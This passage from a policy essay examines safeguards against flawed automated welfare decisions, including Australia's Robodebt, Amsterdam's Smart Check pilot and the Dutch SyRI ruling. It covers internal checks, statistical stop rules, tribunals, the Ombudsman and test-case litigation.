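The model would also make it harder for her to learn what went wrong. Under the averaging rule, an honest department would tell her it had assumed A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, and she would see at once that this was false. If it used the model, it might tell her that people with her work history often under-report income. That could be true, and she can't disprove a claim about other people. Interviews in *Unveiling algorithmic power* (2023), a study of Australia's disability insurance scheme, suggest that disabled people form their own judgments of such systems without fully understanding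 them. So she may rightly suspect that the decision is unfair without being able to say why.

#### The caseworker

A caseworker who opened a file under the averaging rule would see the same income in every fortnight, which is rare among people on unemployment benefits. After seeing this in three or four files, the caseworker could describe the fault exactly and predict whom it would affect next. Investigators for the Royal Commission later used these runs of identical fortnights to identify which tribunal cases involved Robodebt.

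A model's bias can be visible in an agency's records long before any one employee could notice it. Suppose a model wrongly flags 26 percent of honest claimants born abroad and 10 percent of other honest claimants, the same ratio as in the Flemish study. A caseworker who handles 20 honest claimants from each group would expect about five wrong flags in the first group and two in the second, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 400 in each group, the expected numbers would be 104 and 40, a gap too large to be credibly explained by chance.

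But an analyst with access to the model could copy the woman's record, change only her postcode and run the model again. Nobody can do the same with an officer's hunch, so in this sense a learned model is easier to examine than a human being, provided the agency allows it.

#### The judge

Against averaging, a judge has a simple question to answer, and one ruling settles it for everybody whose debt rests on the average alone.

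A learned model probably would not have changed this ruling, at least for debts. A prediction based on other people's files is no better evidence of her fortnightly earnings than an average is, so the A$2,900 debt should fail under the same law for the same reason. Huggins (2021) describes a split between scholars who think machine learning can fit comfortably within existing administrative law and those who see a tension. On this point, the first group looks right.

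Carney is more pessimistic. He imagines two schemes, one with every feature of Robodebt except its illegality, and one that runs on machine learning or a language model and promises similarly attractive savings. He doubts that, under the law before the recent reforms, either would have ended without a change of government. His first example is stronger, because legality, rather than the type of software, made the difference in the Robodebt case.

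The model becomes much harder to challenge when the law requires a judgment instead of a fact. A University of Technology Sydney article (UTS, 2026) argues that automating such decisions is more dangerous because they have no single right answer. Its example is a bill that would allow automatic decisions about a disabled person's support needs and access to funding. If the woman were asking for home support and the model offered her ten hours a week, a judge could not settle the matter with payslips. Even if she won, the ruling might show only that the model was wrong in her case. To prove that it was also wrong about people like her, she would need statistics that the agency holds.

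Fixed rules can have the same advantage if parliament adopts them. Falck describes how reforms to the disability scheme lawfully replaced judgment within standards with classification under lists across the whole system. A judge can't find a list unlawful merely because it gives a bad result.

The other way a model can escape review is by stopping short of a decision. If it only chose whose file the department opens, the woman would have nothing to appeal until an officer acted. Van Toorn and Carney's idea of algorithmic "grey holes" is useful here. In law, a grey hole is an area where protections exist on paper but are too thin to restrain the government, and a computer can create one without anyone repealing any rights.

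Australia has had something very close to this for decades. The Job Seeker Classification Instrument is a statistical model that predicts which unemployed people will struggle to find work and determines whether they get intensive help or an online service. People who don't meet the obligations of their assigned service risk losing their benefits. Yet the tribunal can't review the assignment, because the law doesn't treat it as a final decision. The government keeps the method secret and publishes no error rates, and caseworkers can't routinely override the result, although a health professional may reassess people in special circumstances. In Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, caseworkers use similar tools but keep control of the outcome. The Australian instrument uses logistic regression, an old and simple method that a statistician could check in an afternoon if the government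 released the formula and the data. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the instrument, but Carney finds too little detail in its plans to be optimistic.

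## Safeguards inside the organization

Robodebt went ahead even though the Department of Human Services had its own lawyers, a legal checklist for budget proposals, a pilot, and compliance officers who could read a payslip. Many of the Royal Commission's recommendations strengthen safeguards that, like these, depend on an organization's own staff. The government accepted all 56 recommendations by its count, seven of them only in principle, according to CPSU's *Government response Robodebt Royal Commission Report*, a statement by the main public service union. How much each recommended safeguard would achieve under pressure depends largely on who can bypass it.

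### Independent legal advice

The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought the most obvious protection was a written opinion from a competent lawyer outside the department, confirming that a budget measure complied with the law. Officials would attach the opinion to the papers for the Expenditure Review Committee. The Anti-Corruption Commission believed the Royal Commission had already called for independent legal advice.

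The Royal Commission's wording, reproduced in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), is weaker than that. A proposal has to state whether it needs new legislation and include any legal advice on that point. If there is such advice, the proposal must also say whether the Australian Government Solicitor, a legal practice that works for federal agencies, agrees with it. The wording doesn't require a department to get legal advice. The government added that a department that couldn't determine whether it needed legislation should say so, which is at least better than falsely ticking a checklist, as happened with Robodebt.

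The government agreed only in principle to attach legal advice, because it thought "clear, concise and succinct summaries" would help ministers more than whole opinions. That is a realistic view of ministers, who seldom opened attachments in 2015. But the department that wants the money helps write the summary, and the mention of averaging disappeared from Robodebt's proposal while officials were drafting a short document for cabinet. A full opinion would mainly help officials in the Department of Finance and elsewhere, who have more time to compare it with the proposal.

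Independent legal advice can also fail if the department describes a different scheme to the lawyer. The March 2015 paper stated that the way income was assessed would not change, so a lawyer who read only that paper could in good faith have called the measure lawful. The commission thought independent advice would very likely have stopped Robodebt, but this assumes that someone would have told the lawyer about averaging. If so, the commission is probably right, since the lawyers who considered the actual method in 2014, 2018 and 2019 all found problems with it. Giving the lawyer a worked case would make deception harder. For example, the department could have asked whether it was allowed to demand A$6,793.80 from a woman who had truthfully reported no income.

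Outsiders can't check whether the new rules are working, because cabinet papers are confidential. The Royal Commission recommended repealing the section of the freedom of information law that exempts them, and the government refused.

### Documented savings assumptions

Two recommendations require Services Australia and the Department of Social Services to record the assumptions and data sources behind the savings they expect from compliance measures, and to give that record to Finance. Under these rules, Robodebt officials would have had to name a source for the share of mismatches they expected to become debts. Andrew Whitecross had already warned Human Services that a mismatch didn't establish a debt.

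Whoever chooses the source can still defeat this safeguard. Human Services could have cited its results from the 20,000 worst files of each year, which were genuine but weak evidence about the other files. Finance might have noticed, but it was assessing dozens of proposals for the same budget deadline.

The documentation would be more useful if the department had to replace its estimates with pilot results before the government counted the money. The agency in the earlier example forecast A$144 million but collected A$42 million. If it had run a pilot first and booked only A$42 million, there would have been no A$102 million shortfall to explain.

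### Deadlines for draft advice

In response to the neglected Clayton Utz draft, the Royal Commission also recommended that officials at Social Services and Services Australia either have draft legal advice finalized within three months or record why they haven't. Under that rule, officials would have had until November 2018, a year before averaging ended, to obtain a final opinion that the method was unlawful or record why they had left the draft unfinished.

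The government accepted this, but the guidance it describes is looser. Social Services tells staff to have outside advice finalized "as soon as is practicable", and Services Australia asks for a file note when that isn't practicable. The government's description of the guidance doesn't mention three months.

The rule also has gaps. It covers only legal advice, so PwC's report could still have stayed in draft. An official who expects bad news can ask for the lawyer's view by phone. The official can also keep sending questions, because the Services Australia version lets a draft stay open while questions remain.

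In May 2023 the Attorney-General's Department told the heads of legal services across the public service that they could not disregard advice just because it was a draft. The employment penalties were an early test of this guidance. Ten months later, DEWR received the draft advice on its payment cancellations but let them continue for more than three months. Natalie James eventually acted on the draft, so the guidance may have helped.

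A deadline for finishing a document doesn't require anyone to act on it by a certain date. A stricter rule would suspend any program 30 days after a draft calls it unlawful, unless a named official gives a signed reason to continue it. At the average rate of 37 cancellations a month, suspension at that point would have prevented most of the more than 100 cancellations that followed the draft.

### Frontline feedback

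The Royal Commission asked Services Australia to consult frontline staff on new programs and managers to review and respond to what staff told them. During Robodebt, staff could already write to their superiors. Colleen Taylor, a long-serving compliance officer, testified that she wrote to Kathryn Campbell in early 2017 describing what was wrong with the scheme. The department went on averaging incomes for more than two years afterward.

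According to the CPSU, Centrelink workers had to carry out a scheme they knew was unethical and illegal. The union is speaking with hindsight, and many officers probably had no view on whether the scheme was legal, but several of their warnings were accurate. Managers can block feedback by the way they sort it. They can send a complaint about double-counted income to the software team but treat a complaint about income averaging as an objection to policy, which staff aren't supposed to decide.

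Staff feedback would be harder to ignore if it triggered a check. For example, if ten officers independently reported the same fault, a rule could require the agency to examine a random sample of the affected cases and publish the result.

### Protected disclosure

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing that the law allows someone to make without punishment. Under Australia's Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013, federal employees normally have to report inside government first, to a supervisor or a designated officer. The agency concerned often investigates itself. An employee can go to the press only in limited circumstances, for instance if the internal investigation was inadequate.

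The Act doesn't protect people for disagreeing with government policy, so a Centrelink officer who called averaging unfair might have fallen outside it. Calling it unlawful would have given the officer a better claim, but few compliance officers knew the law well enough to do that with confidence. The head of Human Services would also have been responsible for any investigation inside the department, which was defending the scheme.

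Internal disclosure can fail, as it did for Richard Boyle, a debt collector at the Australian Taxation Office. In 2017 Boyle made an internal disclosure about aggressive methods of recovering tax debts. The office rejected it, and he went to journalists the following year. A Senate committee later called the office's investigation superficial. Prosecutors charged Boyle over how he had gathered his evidence, including recordings and photographs, and the courts held that whistleblower law protected his disclosure but not the evidence-gathering that preceded it. He pleaded guilty to some charges and avoided a conviction in 2025. An employee who read about his case would have good reason to keep quiet, or to report a concern without collecting proof, which would make the concern easier to dismiss.

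The government strengthened the Act in July 2023 and promised a second stage of reform. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier AI companies to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Companies must give employees who file reports monthly updates and share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter. This makes it harder for a middle manager to bury a report, but the directors may have as much to lose from a delay as anyone else.

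### Override

An override lets a person replace a system's result with their own decision. It works only if that person sees the case, has time to examine it and won't suffer for disagreeing. Software can make an override impossible, as in the Targeted Compliance Framework, or a rule can forbid it, as in aged care. Michigan's investigators had the power to reject a fraud finding, but reviewers still reversed 44 percent of the cases the investigators had handled.

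Before the Royal Commission reported, Pia Andrews, a specialist in digital government, warned that people too readily assume a qualified reviewer guarantees an ethical result. *A Trust Framework for Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Andrews, 2022) argues that reviewers often lack training, that they work under pressure from above, and that people are bad at handling complex systems. Andrews wants to keep human review and add measurement to it.

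An agency could measure how well staff overrides catch errors by comparing the override rate with the error rate in a random sample of cases. If 7 percent of sampled decisions are wrong but staff override only 0.5 percent of decisions, they are missing more than nine in ten errors, even if every override is correct.

Australian lawmakers disagree about whether computers should make discretionary decisions. Anne Ruston's aged care bill would require the assessment tool to "support, not replace, professional judgement", according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. In April the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney wrote in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that new government tools left people little capacity to override them. Her own bill, introduced in September, would generally ban the automation of discretionary judgments,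 but the government's disability insurance bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. In a LinkedIn post quoted by iTnews, former human rights commissioner Ed Santow argued that such decisions would be harder to review.

### An official with power to pause

Australian department heads already have the power to pause most of what their departments do. Brookes (2026) reports in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* that Campbell's department used this power for a few months in 2017, while James's pause lasted more than two years. The AI companies that paused training in 2026 also relied on decisions by their own managers.

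Unlike Campbell, James had a written opinion that the decisions might be unlawful. She also worked for a government that had set up the Royal Commission and could hardly attack her for taking its lessons seriously. An official's power to pause is therefore of little use unless they have evidence that something is wrong and can reasonably expect to keep their job. The prime minister can have a department head removed, so even the most senior official may hesitate. Andrews similarly considers monitoring pointless unless skilled staff can act on what it finds.

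### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a model to detect welfare fraud, found that it performed badly in a pilot, and stopped using it. Reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in 2025, after the city gave them access to several versions of the model.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and pass doubtful ones to an investigator. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to help choose which applications to investigate, while the investigator would still decide whether anything was wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer honest people, treat groups more fairly and catch more mistakes.

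The developers trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics, including previous benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnicity. The model, an explainable boosting machine, added up a score for each characteristic, so officials could see why someone's total was high.

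#### Fairness before and after correction

The team measured fairness by comparing how often the model flagged people in different groups whose applications were in order. If it flags 50 of 500 honest Dutch applicants (10 percent) and 100 of 500 honest applicants of other nationalities (20 percent), an honest foreign applicant is twice as likely to face a pointless investigation.

The first version of Smart Check had a bias of this kind against people without Dutch nationality, even though nationality was not one of its inputs, presumably because other characteristics were correlated with it. The developers corrected the bias by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others in training. On the old data, this largely removed the difference.

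The city then ran the corrected model on real applications for about three months in 2023. The bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation.

The training data may be part of the explanation. Caseworkers had already picked out those 3,400 people as suspicious, whereas the pilot covered ordinary applicants. A model that is fair among people already under suspicion might not be fair among all applicants. Chance may also have played a part in a pilot this short.

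#### Why the city stopped

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. The city had spent about €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. Adjusting the model again would have cost more with no guarantee of a better result, and Groot Wassink would have had to defend it to a city council that knew about the childcare benefits scandal. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although its own analysis had found bias in their decisions too.

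Weak financial pressure probably explains part of this. The city projected savings of €2.4 million, a tiny fraction of its multibillion-euro budget. There is no sign in the reporters' account that it had already spent them. Caseworkers were still doing the job, so stopping left no gap in the service.

But the city had some financial reason to continue. Dutch cities pay for welfare out of a national grant and can generally keep what they don't spend. If another €250,000 had bought a 20 percent chance of saving €2.4 million, the expected gain would have been €480,000, nearly twice the cost. The political pressure was to stop, because a city politician in 2023 had more to fear from a second scandal than from a failed pilot.

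Smart Check is good evidence that a pilot can stop a bad system when nobody depends on the savings, but it hardly shows that pilots are a robust safeguard, because this one faced little pressure. Robodebt also had pilots, and their results should have worried people. The biggest difference is that Australian ministers had approved the savings before the first pilot began.

### A stop rule in numbers

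Groot Wassink decided what to do after he had seen the results. With a stop rule, an organization makes that decision before deployment, when nobody yet has a bad result to explain. Here is an example for a system that raises benefit debts:

1. Before launch, the agency sets a limit of 3 percent wrong decisions. It defines a wrong decision as one that an experienced officer with the full evidence and the relevant law would not have made.
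2. Every month someone outside the program picks 200 decisions at random, whether or not anyone has appealed.
3. Officers check all 200 by hand and find that 14 are wrong, or 7 percent.
4. They work out how far chance could have distorted this figure. The 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 11 percent.
5. Even the low end is above 3 percent, so the system stops.

The interval matters because a different sample of 200 decisions would have given a slightly different count. If the true error rate were exactly 3 percent, the officers would expect six wrong decisions and would find 14 or more in only about 3 of every 1,000 samples, so the agency can't plausibly blame the result on bad luck.

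Most results would be less clear:

| Wrong decisions out of 200 | 95 percent interval | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Entirely below 3 percent | Carries on |
| 2 to 11 | Includes 3 percent | Checks more decisions |
| 12 or more | Entirely above 3 percent | Stops |

In the middle row, a manager under pressure would argue for carrying on without more checks. If the true error rate were 5 percent, only about 30 percent of monthly samples would contain 12 or more errors, so the system might run for months well over its limit. Checking 800 decisions would usually show whether the rate is over the limit. If 40 of them were wrong, the interval would be about 3.7 to 6.7 percent, and the system would stop.

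The rule would sometimes stop an acceptable system too. If the true error rate were exactly 3 percent, the sample would have about a 2 percent chance each month of containing 12 or more wrong decisions, or roughly 20 percent over a year. A stop would delay debt collection by a few weeks, but the agency could still collect the debts afterward.

A large program needs a limit on the number of errors as well as the percentage. At Robodebt's 20,000 letters a week, a 3 percent error rate would still mean 600 wrong letters. The rule also catches only errors that fit its definition. Officers who compared each cancelled payment under the Targeted Compliance Framework with the department's procedure instead of the Act would have found no errors.

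### Who holds the rule

If the program's manager applies the rule, the manager can declare that the sample was unrepresentative, reclassify a few errors or ask for another month. Any of these might be reasonable in a particular case, so the rule has to allow judgment but assign it to someone who doesn't need the savings.

The holder should choose the sample, appoint the checkers, and have no responsibility for the program's budget. The system should also need the holder's signature every month to keep running, so that a delay in signing stops the system and protects the people it might wrongly accuse. Nobody should be able to change the limit between drawing a sample and acting on it.

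Someone senior will still have the power to waive the rule in an emergency. A waiver should therefore be public, name the person who granted it and expire after a fixed time. A minister would find it much harder to sign a statement that 7 percent of debts were wrong and that collection would continue than to leave a report in draft.

If the budget includes all the savings forecast for the system, everyone counting on that money will put pressure on the official responsible for the system. The finance ministry could leave part of the savings out of the budget until the system has passed several checks.

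Even so, an organization can repeal its own rules. Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause was a stop rule, and Anthropic removed it when competition increased. A stop rule offers limited protection if the organization can rewrite it and dismiss the person who enforces it. The organization would be unable to waive the rule only if a legislature or regulator controlled it.

### What "implemented" means

The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) gives the official status of the recommendations in November 2024. Later sources update some of them:

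| Safeguard | November 2024 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on whether a proposal needs legislation | Implemented | Implemented |
| Legal advice attached to the proposal | Implemented, as summaries | Implemented |
| Savings assumptions documented | Ongoing | Implemented by February 2026 |
| Documentation given to Finance | Implemented | No change needed |
| Consultation and feedback for frontline staff | Implemented | No change needed |
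| Legal framework for automated decisions | Ongoing | Still in development in July 2026 |
| Body to audit automated decisions | Ongoing | Reportedly still open in March 2026 |

The February 2026 entries come from the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which also heard that most of the recommendations on government lawyers were complete. It did not say whether these included the recommendations on draft advice. The March entry comes from BTW Media.

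According to the table, the government had finished giving Finance the documentation behind its savings forecasts but was still producing that documentation. Both could be true if Finance received whatever existed, but it is hard to see how Finance could have tested assumptions that nobody had fully written down.

Different parts of the government also counted implemented recommendations differently. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms* claimed 28 were fully implemented less than a year after the government's response. The Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage* said that Services Australia had implemented 25 of its 26, with 11 of them awaiting final assurance from an independent body. The official table listed at least five of those 25 as ongoing. The 11 awaiting assurance may explain the difference,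 in which case the agency was calling its work implemented before the independent body had confirmed it.

Outside critics focus on the recommendations that haven't been implemented. The Australian Greens complain that the government still hasn't restored a six-year limit on recovering old debts, which would have spared people from searching for old payslips. The government accepted that recommendation only in principle. Open Forum's *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* includes a similar complaint from ACOSS.

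The finished items deserve as much scrutiny as the unfinished ones, because "implemented" means that officials have carried out what the government promised, which may be less than the Royal Commission asked for. The recommendation to attach legal advice counts as implemented even though the government chose summaries instead. For frontline feedback, the government could point to the "variety of mechanisms" that Services Australia already had.

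The statuses also don't show how a safeguard performs under pressure. The National Anti-Corruption Commission relied on them when it decided that no further recommendations were needed. It got them from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which was responsible for carrying out several of the existing recommendations.

A government could test its safeguards by having a small team write ten budget proposals, each with a hidden legal fault, such as a calculation that contradicts the statute, and send them through the normal process in the busiest weeks before a budget. The reviewers would know that tests happen, but not which proposals were fakes. Ministers would have some reason to trust the process if the reviewers caught nine, but if they caught only three, the government would learn, before a real proposal with such a fault got through, that its safeguards didn't work.

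## Courts, watchdogs and other outside checks

Safeguards inside an organization depend on people whose budgets or careers may suffer if a system stops. Outsiders have less to lose, but several had a chance to stop Robodebt and didn't. In the preface to her report, which Tasmanian Times reprints, Holmes named four bodies that had failed to hinder the scheme: the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates the government's legal services. Outside checks should be judged by whether the agency changed its conduct and how long that took.

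### From the first warning to the stop

| System | First recorded warning | First adverse ruling or report | Stopped | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | November 2014, from government lawyers | 8 March 2017, a tribunal ruling | 19 November 2019 | A court case two weeks from its hearing |
| Dutch childcare benefits | By early 2015, in parents' objections | 8 March 2017, a ruling by the highest administrative court | No single date; the cabinet resigned in early 2021 | Journalists, members of parliament and a parliamentary inquiry |
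| SyRI, a Dutch risk-scoring system | 2014, from the privacy regulator | February 2020, a district court judgment | February 2020 | The same judgment |
| MiDAS | By April 2015, in a federal lawsuit | 2016, a state audit | August 2015 | The agency itself, with the lawsuit pending |

The Australian tribunal and the Dutch Council of State ruled against their governments on the same day, but neither agency gave up its method. The Dutch authority was still fighting over compensation that June, when its negotiations with parents broke down. Robodebt continued for two years and eight months after the tribunal's ruling.

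Michigan stopped soonest, before any adverse ruling or report. The reason may have been the lawsuit or the backlog of more than 26,000 appeals. Stopping was also relatively easy because the agency still had investigators who could decide fraud cases. But the agency kept defending its past findings in court until 2022, so the harm continued after the date in the table, which marks only the end of new automatic accusations.

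The Dutch childcare case has no stop date because it concerned a whole way of enforcing the rules rather than a single program that someone could switch off. The courts were also part of the problem, because for years the Council of State accepted the tax authority's strict reading of the law, under which a parent who couldn't account for part of the daycare costs could lose the entire benefit. The Council changed its position only in October 2019.

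### Tribunal rulings that bound no one else

Terry Carney, the law professor, was still a member of the Australian tribunal in March 2017, when he wrote the ruling in the table. It was the first of five in which he found Robodebt unlawful, according to *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the Department of Social Services' transcript of minister Bill Shorten's speech to parliament.

Few recipients got as far as the tribunal. The department first made them ask the original decision-maker to reconsider, which no law required, and then go through a formal internal review. Browne and Brumby-Rendell (2020), who worked for Victoria Legal Aid, explain in *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* that the department often refused to reconsider a debt until the person supplied payslips or bank statements. Only 1.1 percent of debts received a formal internal review, and many reviewers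 simply averaged the income again. Carney adds that the department avoided or delayed making the formal decision that a person needed before going to the tribunal.

People who did reach the tribunal usually won. Shorten told parliament that the Royal Commission had found 424 cases, out of more than 500, in which the tribunal rejected averaging for all or part of a debt. He also said government lawyers never argued in these cases that any law supported the method. Shorten was attacking his political opponents, but the tribunal's record is damaging even on Carney's lower count of about 210 rulings that the scheme was unlawful. The larger number probably includes cases in which the tribunal corrected one debt without ruling on the scheme.

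The rulings didn't change the policy because of how the tribunal worked. It first heard social security cases in private and didn't publish its reasons. Either side could then appeal to a second level, where hearings and rulings were public. Carney argues that the government never appealed because a loss there would have applied to every averaged debt. By not appealing, the department could give up one debt and keep using the method on everyone else. If the average debt was about A$3,000, losing all 424 cases cost it about A$1.3 million, less than 0.1% of the A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts.

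The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the decisions, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, and that the lack of appeals spared the government bad publicity. Some officials may not have known the reasoning they were rejecting. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the scheme, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

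The government replaced the tribunal in October 2024 with the Administrative Review Tribunal, which has more ways to make a ruling count:

- It can publish anonymized versions of important social security decisions.
- Its president can send a case to a special panel, whose rulings other members must take into account.
- It can refer a recurring problem to ministers, department heads or the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that the government has revived. A department then has three months to report to the council on what it has done.

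These powers would have made it much harder to ignore 210 rulings in private. Their record so far is mixed. The tribunal made its first referral in December 2024, over the error that had assigned people's earnings to the wrong benefit periods. The council declined to investigate in March 2025, which may have been reasonable because the department had already suspended recovery of the affected debts. But outside lawyers, not the tribunal, discovered by chance that the government had been cancelling unemployment payments unlawfully since 2022.

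Second-level social security hearings are also no longer public, so outsiders depend on the tribunal to publish its decisions. It had finalized 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and published 104 social security decisions by the end of July. A department can still settle a case before the tribunal rules, and people who never appeal don't benefit from other people's appeals unless someone applies the results more widely.

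### An Ombudsman who could only recommend

The Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate an agency and publish his findings, but he can't order it to stop. His influence therefore depends on good information and a willingness to say unwelcome things, and both fell short in April 2017. Officials had misled him about the legal advice, and his report accepted that Robodebt's rules reflected the law, a month after the tribunal had ruled that they didn't. The ruling was private, so readers of his report couldn't have known about it.

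The deception doesn't explain everything. Carney writes that the Royal Commission found a culture of "keeping in with government", in which the Ombudsman's office left strong powers unused and kept its doubts about the scheme's legality out of its reports. The Ombudsman's governing act allowed the legal question to be referred to the tribunal. A referral would have moved the question from the department's lawyers to a body that had started to answer it correctly.

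Ministers and the department then used his report to defend the scheme, so in this instance the outside check helped it survive.

In 2025 Parliament gave department heads and their staff a duty to help the Ombudsman with his investigations, and gave him wider access to agency records. The Royal Commission also wanted him to log his communications with any agency he investigates on his own initiative, which would make it easier to see who had influenced a report. Under the new duty, the officials who withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers would have been breaking a specific law. But the Ombudsman had both the 2014 and 2017 opinions when he decided not to question the scheme's legality, and no new power would have changed that decision.

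His more recent reports, on employment penalties and aged care, have been far more critical. The agency had paused the penalties before he reported, and the aged care department did not accept his main recommendation.

### The test case that ended averaging

Madeleine Masterton was the first person to challenge a Robodebt debt in the Federal Court. In June 2018 the department claimed she owed A$3,725.04 from several years earlier, when she was studying and working part-time. Victoria Legal Aid filed her case in February 2019. Within a week the department had cut the debt to A$602.87, and a second recalculation reduced it to zero. The government then argued there was nothing left for the court to decide.

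Victoria Legal Aid filed another case in June, for Deanna Amato. The department had sent eight letters to an address she had left, and she learned of her debt only when it took her tax refund of A$1,709.87. She had worked full-time for part of the year and casually after she began studying, so averaging had overstated her income almost fourfold for the six fortnights in question. After she sued, officials used their legal powers to get payslips from her employer, which they could have done at the start. They found that she had been overpaid A$1.48, waived that debt and returned the money they had taken. Documents her lawyers later obtained indicated that the department had underpaid her by about A$480.

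With Amato's debt gone, the government could have made the same argument again. The case survived because the government wouldn't agree to pay interest on the money it had taken, as the University of Sydney's interview with Carney explains. The interest came to A$92, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019).

The case ended quickly after Amato's lawyers filed their written arguments in November 2019. One week later, and two weeks before the hearing, the department told its staff to stop raising debts based only on averaging. The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the following Monday the government conceded the main points in a letter to the court. On 27 November a judge made orders that both sides had agreed to. The court declared the demand for payment invalid because the department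 had no evidence that could show Amato owed anything. Its only evidence about her fortnightly earnings was her own declarations, which contradicted the average.

The government never defended averaging before a judge, so the hearing date seems to have mattered more than any legal argument. But the Solicitor-General had also advised in September that the method was unlawful, a Senate committee was holding hearings, and a law firm had announced a class action, so the effects of these pressures can't be completely separated. Still, the department had ignored similar advice in 2018, when it was not about to have to explain itself in open court.

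The two cases took nine months in total to end a practice that had continued through 32 months of tribunal rulings. They could have started much earlier. Carney cites a 1977 case in which Australia's highest court ruled within months against the government's refusal to pay unemployment benefits to school leavers over the summer. Robodebt's victims had the same right to sue, but a lawsuit costs far more than most of them owed, and they had little reason to continue once the government cancelled their debts. Court review therefore depended on a legal aid office willing to sue and a client who persisted. Carney warns that nothing prevents a future government from bringing back instructions that forbid legal aid offices to take public interest cases.

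### A judgment against secrecy

SyRI (System Risk Indication) let Dutch public bodies pool data on people's work, benefits and taxes, and flagged some people for fraud investigation. The authorities used it only in neighborhoods with many low-income households. Civil rights groups sued the state in 2018, and in February 2020 the district court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI. The court held that the legislation violated the right to private life, mainly because it was too opaque. The state hadn't disclosed the risk model, so neither the court nor the people SyRI scored could check how it worked.

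The groups didn't have to prove that the system had wrongly flagged anyone, which would have been nearly impossible without access to the model. A claimant faces the same problem when an agency bases its suspicion on statistics about other people. OpenGlobalRights notes that the court also mentioned a risk of unintended bias against poor people and immigrants, but the court didn't need to establish that any bias had occurred.

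The target of the lawsuit mattered as much as the argument. Amato challenged a single debt, which the government could cancel, whereas the Dutch groups challenged the law that authorized the whole system, so refunding an individual could not have ended their case.

A government can also get around a court ruling against secrecy more easily, by publishing more about the next system or writing a new law with better safeguards on paper. The Dutch government soon proposed legislation that critics called "Super-SyRI", which would let agencies and private companies share even more data. It also promised a public register of government algorithms, which it might not have done without the lawsuit and the childcare scandal.

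### Class actions, journalists and parliaments

The government could not end a class action with the tactic it used against Masterton, because settling with one member leaves the others' claims in place. The law firm Gordon Legal filed one in November 2019, and almost 10,000 people had registered by early February. By then the department had given up averaging. The prospect of a class action may have hastened that decision but did not cause it by itself. The case did force the government to pay compensation, and a further settlement, which the government agreed to in 2025 and the court approved in 2026, made the eventual bill much larger. A bill that size might deter a treasury that plans a decade ahead.

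Journalists got the fastest result, a pause in January 2017, but it led only to repairs to the website. Publicity works best when readers can understand the fault from one person's story, such as a debt letter sent to someone who had clearly never been overpaid. It worked less well on a legal defect that ministers could deny by quoting the Ombudsman. According to Carney, ministers deflected social media campaigns such as #NotMyDebt, where people shared their experiences.

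Official secrecy limited what reporters and campaigners could find. In 2017 Justin Warren asked for 12 documents under freedom of information law, including the early business plans for Robodebt. The New Daily's *Tribunal rules robodebt documents must be kept under wraps* (2022) reports that a tribunal agreed five years later to release one of them.

Australia's parliamentary committees held public hearings on the scheme in 2017 and 2019. Carney thinks they lacked the expert submissions and staff to uncover the fatal legal flaw. But the hearings gave victims a platform and kept ministers answering questions.

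The Dutch parliament achieved more, partly because some members kept asking for documents. Its inquiry uncovered the Palmen memo and produced a report that led the cabinet to resign. But the inquiry began only after the tax authority had been pursuing families for years, and voters returned the same parties to power. Parliaments can punish a government politically in a way no court can, but only while a majority of members think it worthwhile.

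### What studies of contested systems found

Two studies from 2026 collected cases in which people challenged automated systems, so they offer some evidence beyond the famous scandals.

The larger one, in Stewart's *Beyond Explanation* (2026), covers 168 legal cases between 2012 and 2025, in areas such as employment, housing, health care, credit and government benefits. Stewart searched legal databases, regulators' enforcement records, academic surveys and investigative journalism, and classified each case by how much evidence about the system the challengers had obtained. Full access meant the inputs, the outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases. A challenge succeeded if it led to a judgment or court order, an official finding against the organization, or a settlement of at least US$50,000.

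| Evidence the challengers had | Succeeded | Failed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers with at least some evidence won 93 percent of the cases that had ended, compared with 9 percent for those with none. All six failed cases in the top row concerned online platforms, which US law shields from liability for what their users post, so evidence couldn't have changed the outcome.

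Explanations made no visible difference to whether challenges succeeded. People with evidence succeeded about as often whether the organization had explained its decision in detail, vaguely or not at all. Four challengers had a detailed explanation but no evidence, and all four lost. That fits Robodebt, where a good explanation would have told the claimant that her income had been averaged, but her payslips would have proved the average wrong.

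Stewart does not claim that access to evidence caused these victories, with good reason. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may be readier to order disclosure in cases that look strong, and a challenger who obtains the records and finds nothing wrong may quietly give up. The "none" row also contains only 11 finished cases. If all 17 open ones succeeded, its success rate would rise from 9 to 64 percent.

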